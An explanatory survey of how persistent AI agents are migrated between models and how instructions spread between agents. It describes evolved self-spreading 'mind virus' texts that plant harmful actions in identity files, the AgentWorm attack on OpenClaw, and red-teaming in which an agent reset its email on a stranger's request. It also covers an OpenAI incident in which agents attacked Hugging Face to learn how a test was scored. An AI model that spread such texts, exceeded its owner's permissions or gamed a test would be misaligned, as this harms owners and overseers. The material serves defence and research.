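Alisch and colleagues swapped memories between agents to see what would change, but the owner of a long-lived agent usually wants to replace the model, server or chat service and keep everything else. Zhao and Zhao (2026) describe a procedure for this in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* and test it with Enoch, their open-source agent software.

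### What Enoch stores outside the model

Zhao and Zhao divide an agent into three lasting parts:

- Identity: a private file with the agent's name, relationships and values.
- Memory: its notes, its queue of tasks and any other unfinished work.
- Body: the code, prompts, tools, policies and tests, all under version control.

The model, harness, computer and chat account are replaceable. After a move, the agent starts a fresh session and rebuilds its input from the three parts. The old conversation is only raw evidence, and selected facts from it may be added to memory.

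In a pure move, the identity and body keep exactly the same version. The memory may grow, as long as an auditor can trace it back to the old one. The owner has to authorise any code upgrade as a separate change. The body, the bot account and the server may each have their own name, and a fresh session can mistake one of these for the agent's name. Enoch therefore loads the identity and the body as separate, labelled inputs.

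### How one copy gets permission to continue

A copy of these three parts has the same name and identifier as the original, so neither can show which copy should carry on. Zhao and Zhao use a number, called an epoch, that rises each time control changes. A move has six steps:

1. Fence. The old agent stops taking new work, and Enoch raises the epoch so that it can refuse anything still running under the old one.
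2. Checkpoint. Enoch records the versions of the identity, body and memory, along with pending work.
3. Validate. The new machine checks the files' fingerprints and formats, and whether it has the tools the agent needs.
4. Bind. It connects the agent to a model, a chat service and local credentials.
5. Rehydrate. It loads the private state and opens fresh sessions.
6. Verify and resume. The agent takes a new epoch, settles any action whose outcome is uncertain, and continues the same tasks.

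Suppose the invoice agent leaves its old server at epoch 9. The new server must start at 10 or higher, even if an earlier installation there stopped at 4. If someone restarts the old server, Enoch will not run because the export left that server locked. But the two servers share no lock. If a move fails, an operator can unlock the old server after confirming that no copy is active on the new one, but Enoch does not check this independently.

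An uncertain action might be a payment request that Enoch sent just before a crash. Enoch records each action under a unique key before attempting it. If the payment service recognises repeated keys, Enoch can safely send the request again. If the service can report whether the payment went through, Enoch checks. Otherwise, Enoch stops, because a second request might pay the supplier twice.

### What the tests establish

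In the first test, Zhao and Zhao moved an agent already in use. It went from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and finally from Slack to Telegram. The fingerprints of its identity and memory, the version of its body and 22 old task numbers stayed the same. The agent had no unfinished task during these moves, and they did not test a full exchange of messages on Telegram.

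A second test moved a half-finished task from a laptop to a desktop computer. On the laptop, a model put four records into a standard format, and Enoch saved the result. The desktop verified the saved file and calculated the correct totals from it.

The largest test sent small arithmetic tasks from Codex to Muse, a conversational AI service, and back. Codex calculated a subtotal, Muse multiplied it, and Codex then recalled the answer and a marker that each side had left in memory. A qualifying run and five more round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five comparison runs that stayed on one machine. In another run, Zhao and Zhao killed the program that was waiting for Muse's reply. Enoch kept the saved subtotal, finished the task on a second attempt, and rejected a reply addressed to the first attempt.

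Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of about 55%, since 0.55⁵ is roughly 0.05. A person relayed the messages to Muse, and all the cases shared one conversation, so the runs were neither unattended nor independent. The tests show that Enoch can carry its records through these particular changes, but they do not include a crash during an outside action such as a payment, when a mistake would do the most harm.

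### Authorised continuity and unchanged behaviour

Zhao and Zhao claim that an owner can replace the model without ending the agent's authorised history. They call this authorised continuity, meaning that the records of identity, memory, body and permission connect the new installation to the old one. They do not claim that the agent will behave as it did before.

If the invoice agent moves to a model that misreads faint decimal points, it is still authorized to pay invoices, but it will pay the wrong amounts. A copy that a former employee kept on a laptop might handle every invoice correctly, but it is not authorized to pay any of them.

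Fingerprints and epochs can help establish that the new version is an authorised continuation of the old one. To test behaviour, the owner has to give both versions the same invoices and compare their decisions. Repeat runs of the old version would show how much its decisions normally vary, as in the study by Kang and colleagues. Some difference is likely even if the model stays the same, since changing only the harness altered the results in SkillsBench.

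### A draft format for moving a running agent

Enoch's checkpoints are for other installations of Enoch. *Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)* (van Bussel, 2026) proposes a common format that would let agents move between products from different companies. It is an Internet-Draft, not a standard: a working document hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Van Bussel, of the company Observalytics, submitted it as an individual, and no IETF publication stream has taken it up. The draft expires on 27 December 2026.

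The format has one document for an agent's definition, including its goal, tools and constraints, and another for the state of a running agent. The state document contains these fields:

| Purpose | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identification | Identifiers for the checkpoint, agent and run; time; status |
| Progress | Number of loops so far, completed and remaining steps, named variables, any error |
| Text | Message history and a snapshot of memory |
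| Unfinished business | Tool calls without a result, requests for approval, the state of sub-agents |
| Origin | Source platform, migration token and checksum |

To move an agent, the source platform pauses it, saves this document and issues a signed token that lasts at most 15 minutes. The receiving platform checks the token and the checksum, and confirms it has the agent's definition. It then loads the state, repeats or cancels any pending tool calls, and resumes at the current step.

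The state document has no field for a KV cache. It also leaves out the vectors used for memory search, which the receiving platform recomputes, and it refers to passwords and keys without containing them. If the new model has a smaller context window, the platform drops the oldest messages first, which could delete an instruction that the user typed at the start of the conversation. Constraints in the agent's definition survive because every platform must enforce them.

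The migration steps also leave security gaps. A checksum detects accidental damage, but an attacker who edits the document can calculate a new one. The signed token would prevent this if its signature covered the checksum, but the steps do not require that. Repeating a pending tool call could also pay an invoice twice if the first payment succeeded but the reply was lost.

A saved position also doesn't always show the new model what remains to be done. *Do Not Restart* (2026) separates progress that the new model must preserve from obligations it must still meet. Suppose Agent A has paid an invoice but not yet entered the payment in the accounts. The new model might start again and pay twice, or it might notice the payment and declare the job finished. The proposed method sets the list of remaining obligations before it consults the new model, because a model that writes its own list can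 leave something out unnoticed. The method does not recheck earlier decisions, so it would not catch a payment to the wrong account.

### Three kinds of failure in a transfer

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat each transfer of state as a point where the harness should keep a record and run a check. This includes transfers between agents and within one agent, such as from a conversation into memory. They say a transfer can admit unchecked content, lose information in rewriting, or restore an earlier state incompletely.

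Agent A stored a supplier's new bank account from an email without checking it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a 2024 benchmark in which an agent followed instructions planted in tool output in about a quarter of cases. To catch such content, the harness labels each piece of text with its source and level of trust as it arrives, and copies the label into memory with the text. Ordinary code can then block a payment that depends on an untrusted source.

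Summaries are the best-measured case of lossy rewriting. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary, and a scripted message told the agent to continue. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before the summary but deleted some in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary omitted the constraint in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it. When the researchers repeated the constraint after the summary, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so some agents broke the rule even when it was in their context.

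Wang and colleagues then placed 15 different constraints in long conversations and tried several summarising methods, which kept an average of 17%. Many of these conversations were unrelated chats joined together by the researchers, so a summariser could reasonably have treated an early instruction as no longer in force. But none of the methods kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints from real software requests either. A separate step that extracts the user's constraints and adds them to the summary kept over 90% in the three artificial settings. Shah and Kathrotia build their check on this idea. The harness lists the constraints before any untrusted text arrives, a model looks for each one in the summary, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing.

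Restoration is incomplete when an application undoes a step in one place but leaves it in another. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had an agent consider a plan containing an attacker's address. The application rejected the plan and removed it from the conversation, but kept the KV cache. The agent then had to send a confidential document to an approved recipient. In 25 of 63 combinations of model, source and wording, it sent the document to the attacker, although the address no longer appeared in the text it received. Two of the seven models failed in all nine of their combinations, and three failed in none.

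Rebuilding the cache from the remaining text prevented the failure every time. The fault affects only systems that keep a session's cache after undoing a step. Caches that providers look up by matching the exact text are safe. As a check, Shah and Kathrotia record identifiers for the files, conversation, memory and cache together, then compare them after a rollback.

They tested their records on 120 normal runs and 120 with deliberate faults of six kinds.

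| Records kept | Faults detected | False alarms | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing of agent events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Most of the benefit came from checks that need no model, which typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond each. But Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records. The results show that the records hold enough information to find these six kinds of fault, but they provide little evidence about faults nobody anticipated.

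### How small losses compound

If a constraint survives each handoff with probability *p*, independently of the other handoffs, its chance of surviving *n* of them is *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.95, that is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 after ten handoffs, and 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 after twenty.

For a 95% chance of surviving twenty handoffs, each one would need a survival rate of about 99.7%.

Independence fails when some constraints are easier to lose than others. Suppose half of an agent's constraints always survive and the other half survive each handoff 90% of the time. On average, 95% still survive the first handoff, but after twenty handoffs only 56% remain, including 12% of the fragile ones. Real survival rates vary far more than this. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in one of Wang and colleagues' settings and 6.7% in another.

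Earlier handoffs can also affect later ones. Wang and colleagues found that summarisers kept more constraints from shorter texts, up to about 90% at 10,000 tokens, so a constraint that survives the first long summary may be safer afterwards. If an agent repeats a rule as it works, summarisers have another chance to include it later. But a large web page can fill the context window and force an extra summary, in which a constraint could be lost.

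The loss compounds because each summary starts from the one before. If the harness keeps the original rule in a separate file and copies it from there every time, a failure at the fifth handoff need not affect the sixth. If each copy has a 5% chance of failing, the rule would still have a 95% chance of being present after the twentieth handoff. The harness would also have to update the file when the user withdraws the rule.

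### Taking over a whole state or selected fields

A successor that has to finish a job needs all of its predecessor's unfinished work, but an agent that works alongside others may need only part of what they know. *Mesh Memory Protocol* (Xu, 2026) proposes that such agents divide each message into seven fields: focus, issue, intent, motivation, commitment, perspective and mood. The receiver judges each field separately and stores its own version of what it accepts, which Xu calls a remix. The remix includes the identifiers of its source messages, so an agent can recognise its own earlier claim when another agent repeats it.

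For example, a coding assistant reports that its user is exhausted after eight hours of work. A fitness agent accepts the reported mood and issue, ignores the coding details, and recommends a stretch.

Xu (2026), in *Symbolic-Vector Attention Fusion for Collective Intelligence*, explains how the receiver decides. It turns each field into a vector, blends it with related entries from its own memory, and measures how far the blend has moved from the incoming vector:

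drift = 1 − cosine similarity.

The receiver discards the message as redundant if every field has a drift below 0.10. Otherwise, it accepts the message fully when the overall drift is at most 0.25, accepts it cautiously up to 0.50, and rejects it above that. The receiver accepts any mood that isn't neutral, even when it rejects the rest of the message.

A trained version of this filter chose correctly between full acceptance, caution and rejection 78.7% of the time. Its training data came from 273 invented stories, mostly about wellbeing and productivity, with labels based on rules about which agents would find a message useful. The score does not apply to the version in everyday use, which relies on a simpler formula. Xu also reports that mood emerged from training as the most widely relevant field, but the training penalised the filter for giving mood too little weight compared with the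 other fields, so this result was partly built in.

Such a filter would work poorly for the invoice agent, because two bank account numbers that differ by one digit may produce almost identical vectors, and the receiver could discard a correction as redundant. Exact data can be sent in an optional attachment, but the filter does not examine it. Each remix also rewrites the text, so a chain of remixes can lose a constraint just as a chain of summaries can.

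Copying an agent's whole state preserves its exact details, including any false claims. Agents could instead copy rules, obligations and records of past actions exactly, but filter each other's observations and opinions.

### Two copies at once

If a company restores the invoice agent from a backup without realizing that the original is still running, both copies will have the same memory and see the same unpaid invoice, so both may pay it. Van Bussel's migration steps don't rule this out, because they don't require the source platform to keep its copy stopped. They also don't limit the token to a single use, so two platforms could start the same agent during the 15 minutes the token is valid.

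Enoch's epochs stop a stray copy from acting only where software checks them. A bank does not check them, so a stray copy with a working payment token could still send money. Zhao and Zhao say that stopping such a copy requires the outside service to check the epoch, the owner to cancel the old credentials, or a separate authority to decide which copy may act.

*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a gate that every change to an agent's state must pass. Each proposed change names the exact version it would replace. If two copies of an agent start from version 12 and each proposes a version 13, the gate accepts the first proposal and rejects the second, because version 12 is no longer current. An accepted version includes the agent's authority and a record of its actions, so these can't become inconsistent with its memory. He and Yu used a program to check 2.8 million possible states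 of a simplified model of the gate and found no violation of its rules. This supports the design, but it can't show what happens when an agent bypasses the gate.

One approval can also lead to several payments. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents that retried a task, delegated it or resumed after a crash. Each time, the agent could get a new single-use token under the same approval. The remedy was for the issuer to count uses of the approval itself. With that count, if the finance manager approved one payment, the first copy to pay would use up the approval for both.

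Some owners may want two copies of an agent, for instance to handle more work. Zhao and Zhao allow this if the owner coordinates the copies' authority, but leave open how to merge their memories once they diverge. In the meantime, a company could avoid double payments by dividing its suppliers between two copies of its invoice agent and giving each copy a payment token that works only for the suppliers assigned to it.

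## Instructions that get themselves copied from agent to agent

Some packages spread because their text includes a request to pass it on and the reader complies, whereas a company decides when to copy its invoice agent. In 2025 many of these readers were people. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes chatbot users who carried personas between chats, and between different companies' models, by pasting in texts that the chatbots had helped to write.

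### Seeds and spores

In spring 2025, people began posting on Reddit that their chatbot had "awakened" as a character with its own name. These personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and machine consciousness, and their users published the texts for them. Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, then a sharp rise at the start of April. Most cases began with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Activity fell after OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 7 August, although the company restored it within days.

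Users passed on two kinds of text. A seed is a short prompt that someone pastes into a new chat to bring out a persona of this type. A spore is a longer text that records one particular persona in much more detail, so that the persona can continue in another chat. Users posted seeds online to produce more personas. Most kept their spores to themselves, but some published them, and others shared guides to writing them. A person copied the text at each step, and CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a Reddit user who joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

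Lopez reviewed hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, by hand. She did not use AI to find or record cases because a model might tamper with the results. She tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced a persona that seemed right to her. She does not report how often an ordinary prompt about machine consciousness would produce one.

This evidence shows that the pattern existed, but not how often a seed works. Someone who pasted in a seed, found the result dull and closed the chat would have left nothing on Reddit for Lopez to find. She lists heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of other ChatGPT users. She found few full transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the user or the chatbot first raised the subject. It is also uncertain how often a persona starts a project, such as a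 website or a manifesto. Lopez calls this "a very consistent development", while CivAI puts the figure at about 30% of cases.

### Parasites, believers or a habit of the model

Lopez compares the relationship between user and persona to symbiosis and calls it parasitic when it harms the user. A persona can be parasitic in this sense without having intentions. She judges most of the cases harmful, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, though she considers psychosis uncommon among them.

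*Persona Parasitology* argues that the parasite is the pattern of text that people and models copy, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona can therefore be friendly throughout while the text that produces it does harm. The essay predicts that the harm will depend on how the text spreads. Text that spreads through a long private relationship should do less damage, because it stops spreading if the user can no longer function. Mass posting allows more damage, since the copies remain online even if the user breaks down. The essay expects these different routes to have produced distinct variants by late 2026, and a phenomenon that still looked uniform would count against the theory. It also lists reasons why the analogy with parasites may fail: texts can mix freely, models can plan, and companies replace models within months.

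A commenter on Lopez's post, nostalgebraist, objected that she had left out what the users believed. People who think they have met a suffering mind may post its messages out of kindness, which is misguided but understandable. Lopez answered that a host's good intentions don't make a parasite harmless. That is a fair point about harm, but it doesn't explain why people copied these texts and ignored thousands of others. Predicting which text will spread next requires knowing what readers find convincing.

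Training may also explain part of the pattern. A comment on *Persona Parasitology* suggests that a model rewarded for engagement or approval would learn to produce vaguely spiritual text, since some users respond to it strongly. Similar personas could then appear in thousands of chats without anyone copying them. The timing gives this some support, as Lopez herself suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March 2025 set off the boom. The cases were also concentrated in that model.

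Another commenter asked how much information a seed passes on. If the model already tends towards such personas, the seed may only trigger that tendency and package very little behaviour itself. The available evidence is anecdotal. One user reported that a condensed text recreated the same persona on models from several companies, though reasoning models soon departed from it. Lopez asked several models to interpret a message that a persona had written in emojis. Most found loosely similar themes but agreed little on the details, and Claude Sonnet 4 said it saw no meaning. A better test would give several seeds to one model and one seed to several models. If the personas differed more between models than between seeds, the model would be supplying most of the behaviour.

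### Searching for texts that spread

Researchers can control these conditions when all the readers are agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent that adopts it to pass it on. Some earlier self-spreading prompts relied on software that stored incoming text word for word in a shared memory, so they could spread without any agent agreeing to them. In the paper's experiments, a text spread only if one agent persuaded another through ordinary messages.

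The researchers used an evolutionary search to find such texts. They tested candidates on groups of agents, scored each by how well it spread, and had a language model, Kimi K2.5, revise the candidates based on the scores. Then they repeated the process with the revised texts. They chose Kimi because Claude models refused the task. The search shows that such texts can exist, but not how often they would arise without it.

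Many of the resulting texts used the same vocabulary as Lopez's personas, including resonance, continuity and consciousness. To test whether these themes had survived because they helped a text spread, Papadopoulos and colleagues had the model write new texts that had not been through selection. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the new texts and 99% of the successful ones, while resonance appeared in 29% of the new texts and 22% of the successful ones. When the researchers removed hints of these themes from the request, consciousness or persistence still appeared in 53% of the new texts and resonance in 23%. Most of the vocabulary therefore came from the model that wrote the texts. Two of Lopez's personas may likewise both write about spirals without either having copied the other.

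The themes did help texts spread a little. Texts without them generally spread less well, especially harmful ones, though there were exceptions. The researchers also derived an activation vector for the themes and added it to the internal activations of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-32B. Both models then contacted other agents more often. The texts used to derive the vector may also have contained stronger appeals to spread, so the themes may not explain the whole increase.

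### Six agents on a coding project

The first experiment put six agents in one software project for 30 turns each. Five had ordinary instructions, a shared workspace and private memory files. The sixth had one of the evolved texts in its system prompt and could only send direct messages. The texts promoted whale welfare, AI welfare, the dominance of one country, or the dominance of AI over people.

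At the end, the harness sent the five ordinary agents a warning that their context was about to be wiped and gave them one more turn to write to memory. A judge model scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clear advocacy of the idea, counted as adoption. This standard misses agents that act on an idea without recording it. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, failed to write the AI welfare idea to memory, which the researchers attribute mainly to limited ability.

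The text about AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Benign ideas generally spread more easily. In one run, a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents turned from their coding tasks to a project on translating whale calls. In another, Gemini agents abandoned their work for the cause of AI dominance. They often altered files to make the idea persist, and discussed removing agents that had not joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare, though in one of 20 trials an agent probed the cloud service that hosted the test.

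Most of this spread came directly from the first carrier. When the researchers let that agent contact only one other agent, which could then contact the rest, adoption was low because the idea usually stopped at the second step.

### A chain of agents with wiped conversations

To study how text spreads over multiple hops, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a chain of brief meetings. A carrier meets an agent that has never seen the text. The two work on separate computers, and each has ten turns in which it may send messages. The harness then wipes the conversation, so the text survives only if the new agent has saved it in a file. Each new carrier then meets other fresh agents. The researchers fixed the number of meetings at each hop and divided them among the current carriers, because the number of simulations would otherwise grow exponentially when a text spread successfully.

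The ideas from the coding project did poorly under these conditions, so the researchers ran a new search using the chain itself. They followed the resulting texts for up to ten hops, asked carriers questions designed to reveal the original idea, and scored the answers from 0 to 2.

Some texts kept most of their original idea through every hop, while others spread just as well but lost it. A text about American dominance became advice about the computer systems agents run on. One on AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only a promise that agents would take one another seriously. The ideas changed mainly because agents retold them in their own words and merged them with the standard advice in their identity files to be helpful and resourceful. Texts with instructions to copy them exactly changed less.

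The fact that an instruction has spread is therefore not evidence that it is coherent. If one invoice agent recommends a fraud check to another, the check could reach every agent in the company but lose its mention of bank accounts after several retellings.

### The identity file as a route of spread

The researchers also tested texts designed to prompt an action instead of a belief. Four of the actions were creating a file advertising a fictitious cryptocurrency, secretly marking a user's code, deleting files from the home directory, and running an installation script from an unknown source. The texts for these four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth text, meant to extract secrets, failed completely on Haiku but had some success on Gemini. After a small drop at the second hop, the average rate of spread stayed roughly constant. Agents did not always carry out the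 action as specified, since some inspected the unknown script first.

Each agent could edit its own SOUL.md, which was part of its system prompt, as in OpenClaw. Most new carriers saved the text there. The table shows what happened when they met the next agent.

| Where the carrier kept the text | Share of attempts | Spread succeeded | Carrier did not pass it on | Other agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
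| Identity file, placed there by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file, saved there by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the difference between the last two rows comes from carriers that never tried to pass the text on. Among those that did try, the other agent adopted the text in 71% of cases in the second row (55 of 77) and 55% in the third (17 of 31). Carriers that started with the text in their system prompt usually acted on it, while those that had to find it in a folder often overlooked or dismissed it. In Perrier and Bennett's terms, the text in the folder was retrievable but not active.

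The agents chose where to save the text, so those that used another file may also have been more reluctant to spread it. A direct test would place the same text in different files at random. Even so, owners can take the simple precaution of requiring approval before an agent edits its own identity file.

Susceptibility varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers had put the text in its identity file, and it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its identity file was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, despite having resisted the idea of AI dominance in the coding project, so capable models are not necessarily resistant. The search used Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, which may make other models look safer than they are, but a separate search aimed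 at Sonnet also failed, even with harmless actions.

### When spread grows

A text spreads through a population only if each carrier converts more than one other agent on average. If a carrier meets *c* agents that have not yet adopted the text, and converts each with probability *p*, the average number of new carriers is

*R* = *c* × *p*.

Suppose each carrier has five contacts and a 30% chance of converting each, so *R* is 1.5. One carrier then leads on average to 1.5 new carriers in the first round, 2.25 in the second, and about 58 in the tenth. If the chance is 10% instead, *R* is 0.5 and the expected number in the tenth round is about 0.001.

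Even at *R* = 1.5, a text may die out early through bad luck. The first carrier converts nobody with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. The chance *q* that the whole line eventually dies out is larger, because each contact either rejects the text or adopts it and starts a line that dies out later:

*q* = (0.7 + 0.3*q*)⁵,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.32. About one introduction in three would come to nothing, so a few failed attempts do not prove that a network is safe.

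The same formula gives the number of agents an owner has to protect. If a share *v* of all agents is immune, each carrier converts *R* × (1 − *v*) others, and growth stops once *v* exceeds 1 − 1/*R*. For *R* = 1.5, this is one-third of the agents. The calculation assumes that carriers meet agents at random. If the immune agents all work in one department, the number of carriers can still grow in another.

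According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, a text tends to spread exponentially if each carrier interacts with more than 1/*p* agents, where *p* is the chance that an interaction passes the text on. A carrier would need two contacts at the 55% rate for identity files and six at the 17% rate for other files. These rates come from pairs of agents that had little else to do, so they should not be applied directly to a working company.

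### How well a short warning works

The most effective defence in the experiments was one paragraph in the identity file warning the agent about self-spreading patterns of thought. It made agents almost completely immune to the action texts, and it still worked when the researchers ran their search against warned agents. Some warned agents even persuaded the carrier to remove the text from its own identity file.

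Other conditions offered partial protection. Agents with coding tasks spread the texts less, mainly because carriers focused on leftover project files and failed to mention the texts. Agents were also more suspicious when the harness described the meeting as part of a social network. A definite personality did not protect agents, and one playing a pirate adopted the text in pirate language. Agents with an empty identity file were more susceptible.

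A low infection rate does not show whether warned agents would still accept useful instructions. A finance manager might want every invoice agent to adopt a new fraud check and pass it to its sub-agents, and that request has much the same form as a mind virus. To tell the two apart, an agent needs a way to check who issued the instruction, such as labels that record each text's origin.

Spread was much harder in the researchers' realistic local imitation of the social site Moltbook, where carriers had to publish posts instead of sending direct messages. The search found no successful text. Unrelated posts diluted the message, and carriers' reposts were too weak to convert other agents. The researchers achieved moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by combining the text with conventional malware. They found several attempts in records from the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any was very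 successful.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is "real but currently limited". An effective text is hard to find and may fail on another model. Harmful texts also have to overcome the model's safety training, and a short warning stops most of them. An attacker also often has easier options. On a shared computer, compromising one agent may already give access to everything, and on a social site an attacker can flood the feed with posts.

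They expect this to change if companies give different agents different permissions. An outsider might be able to reach the agent that answers customer emails but not the one that makes payments, and a text that moves from agent to agent could get from the first to the second. It would also be hard to remove, since any carrier the company missed could start the spread again. The experiments may overstate the present danger in some ways, because most agents started with little prior context and could talk freely. They may understate it in other ways, because each agent had only a short time to act and the search was fairly basic.

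### A bias that the messages do not mention

In *Mind Viruses*, anyone reading the messages could see the idea spreading. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested a bias that does not appear in the text. Certain three-digit numbers make a particular model more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite, for no apparent reason. The researchers told the first of six agents to favour such a number and share this preference, and each agent then wrote to the next. Fewer than 1% of the conversations mentioned the target animal, and the researchers discarded those.

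After conversations about numbers linked to lions, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as a model that had had no conversation, and the sixth agent named it 3.1 times as often. Talking about numbers of any kind caused much of this increase. Compared with conversations about random numbers, the linked numbers raised the rate 20-fold in the first agent and 2.1-fold in the sixth. The best linked numbers had a statistically detectable effect on the sixth agent for only three of the ten animals.

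The effect on truthfulness was small. In a three-agent chain, the researchers compared numbers linked to true answers with numbers linked to common misconceptions. Accuracy differed by 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. By comparison, an explicit instruction to behave badly lowered the model's accuracy by about 15 points, from 78.7% to 63.4%.

A filter that searched the messages for the animal, or for a harmful request, would find nothing. But the number has to keep appearing. Its link to the animal is also specific to one kind of model, so agents running different models would not all acquire the same bias. Weckbecker and colleagues tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, in simple conversations. The bias also weakens at each step, so the growth formula, which assumes a constant chance of conversion, does not describe it well.

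### A self-spreading attack on OpenClaw

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, which people already use. They tested unmodified copies on an isolated network, using five language models. Over 2,250 trials, 63% of the attacks succeeded. The infection survived restarts because it had entered the agents' identity files, and in chain tests it spread up to five hops. Attacks through malicious skills succeeded most often, at 82%. Adapted attacks worked about as well on Hermes, which suggests that the weakness lies in a design that both systems share.

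The attack weakened over successive hops mainly because the models altered the text as they passed it on. Such changes also limited the spread of many of the texts in *Mind Viruses*. The two success rates are not comparable because Zhang and colleagues included routes, such as skills and web pages, that do not require one agent to repeat a message accurately to another.

OpenClaw's existing isolation controls stopped the attack completely. Zhang and colleagues also examined public configurations and found none in which the owner had turned on the controls that would break the cycle.

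## Live agents that left messages and files for one another

The texts in *Mind Viruses* and *AgentWorm* spread because someone had designed or selected them to spread. In two cases from 2026, an open laboratory experiment and an accident at OpenAI, working agents took up one another's notes, requests and habits even though nobody had built a package to carry them.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

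Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and unrestricted command lines. Four ran Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on Discord, a chat service. The other two ran Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second one. Each agent could edit its own memory and operating instructions. For two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

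Every agent had an owner, who had configured it and could change its permissions, but other people could contact it too. One researcher who was not the owner asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that a secret existed, and she asked it to delete the email about the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually offered to reset its whole email account, asked her rather than its owner to confirm, and went ahead once she approved. Ash lost access to its mail, and nobody had reliably checked that the password was gone.

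Shapira and colleagues also report that people could deceive agents with a false identity, and that agents passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Together, these faults could make a stranger's instruction appear to come from a colleague, as with the supplier's new bank account in the invoice routine.

The agents also had trouble tracking their own state. One had instructions to check its email and respond when appropriate, but it kept replying to messages it had already answered. The researchers first told it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages so that the mailbox kept the record instead of the agent.

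One failure is enough for an exploratory study like this to prove that a weakness exists. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures occur. The results also can't be used to rank the two models, because the participants chose their own attacks and the models ran on separate servers. The setup went against OpenClaw's security advice that its agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should have no direct access to the agents' chat channels. An owner who followed that advice would block some of these attacks.

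People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used timers or heartbeats to pursue a goal by themselves. The study therefore provides little evidence about what agents pass to one another when no person is involved.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the required way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel and intended each to work alone. But they all got their software packages from the same internal store, and some began leaving messages there.

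METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what the agents did. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and left more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

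The practice was two months old by then. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the first deliberate note to 12 May, when an agent in training needed a file it could not reach and left a message in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own.

### What later agents took from earlier ones

The clearest handoff took place on 9 July. The agent that had started the main board was running low on budget, the amount of work its run allowed. A new agent with the same task and a much larger budget asked for its notes. The first agent posted a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent then skipped inspecting some source code because the file recorded that as done, and took over the research.

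The founder also passed on a mistake. The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks by an unintended route but held them back, because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scoring would check how each agent had obtained its answer. The founder told its successor that the scoring was strict on this point, and the successor organised several large projects around that assumption. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but a commenter on the report's page on the forum LessWrong observes that ExploitGym's public code does contain one, so the assumption was reasonable. METR estimates that the successor sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had received work that traced back to it.

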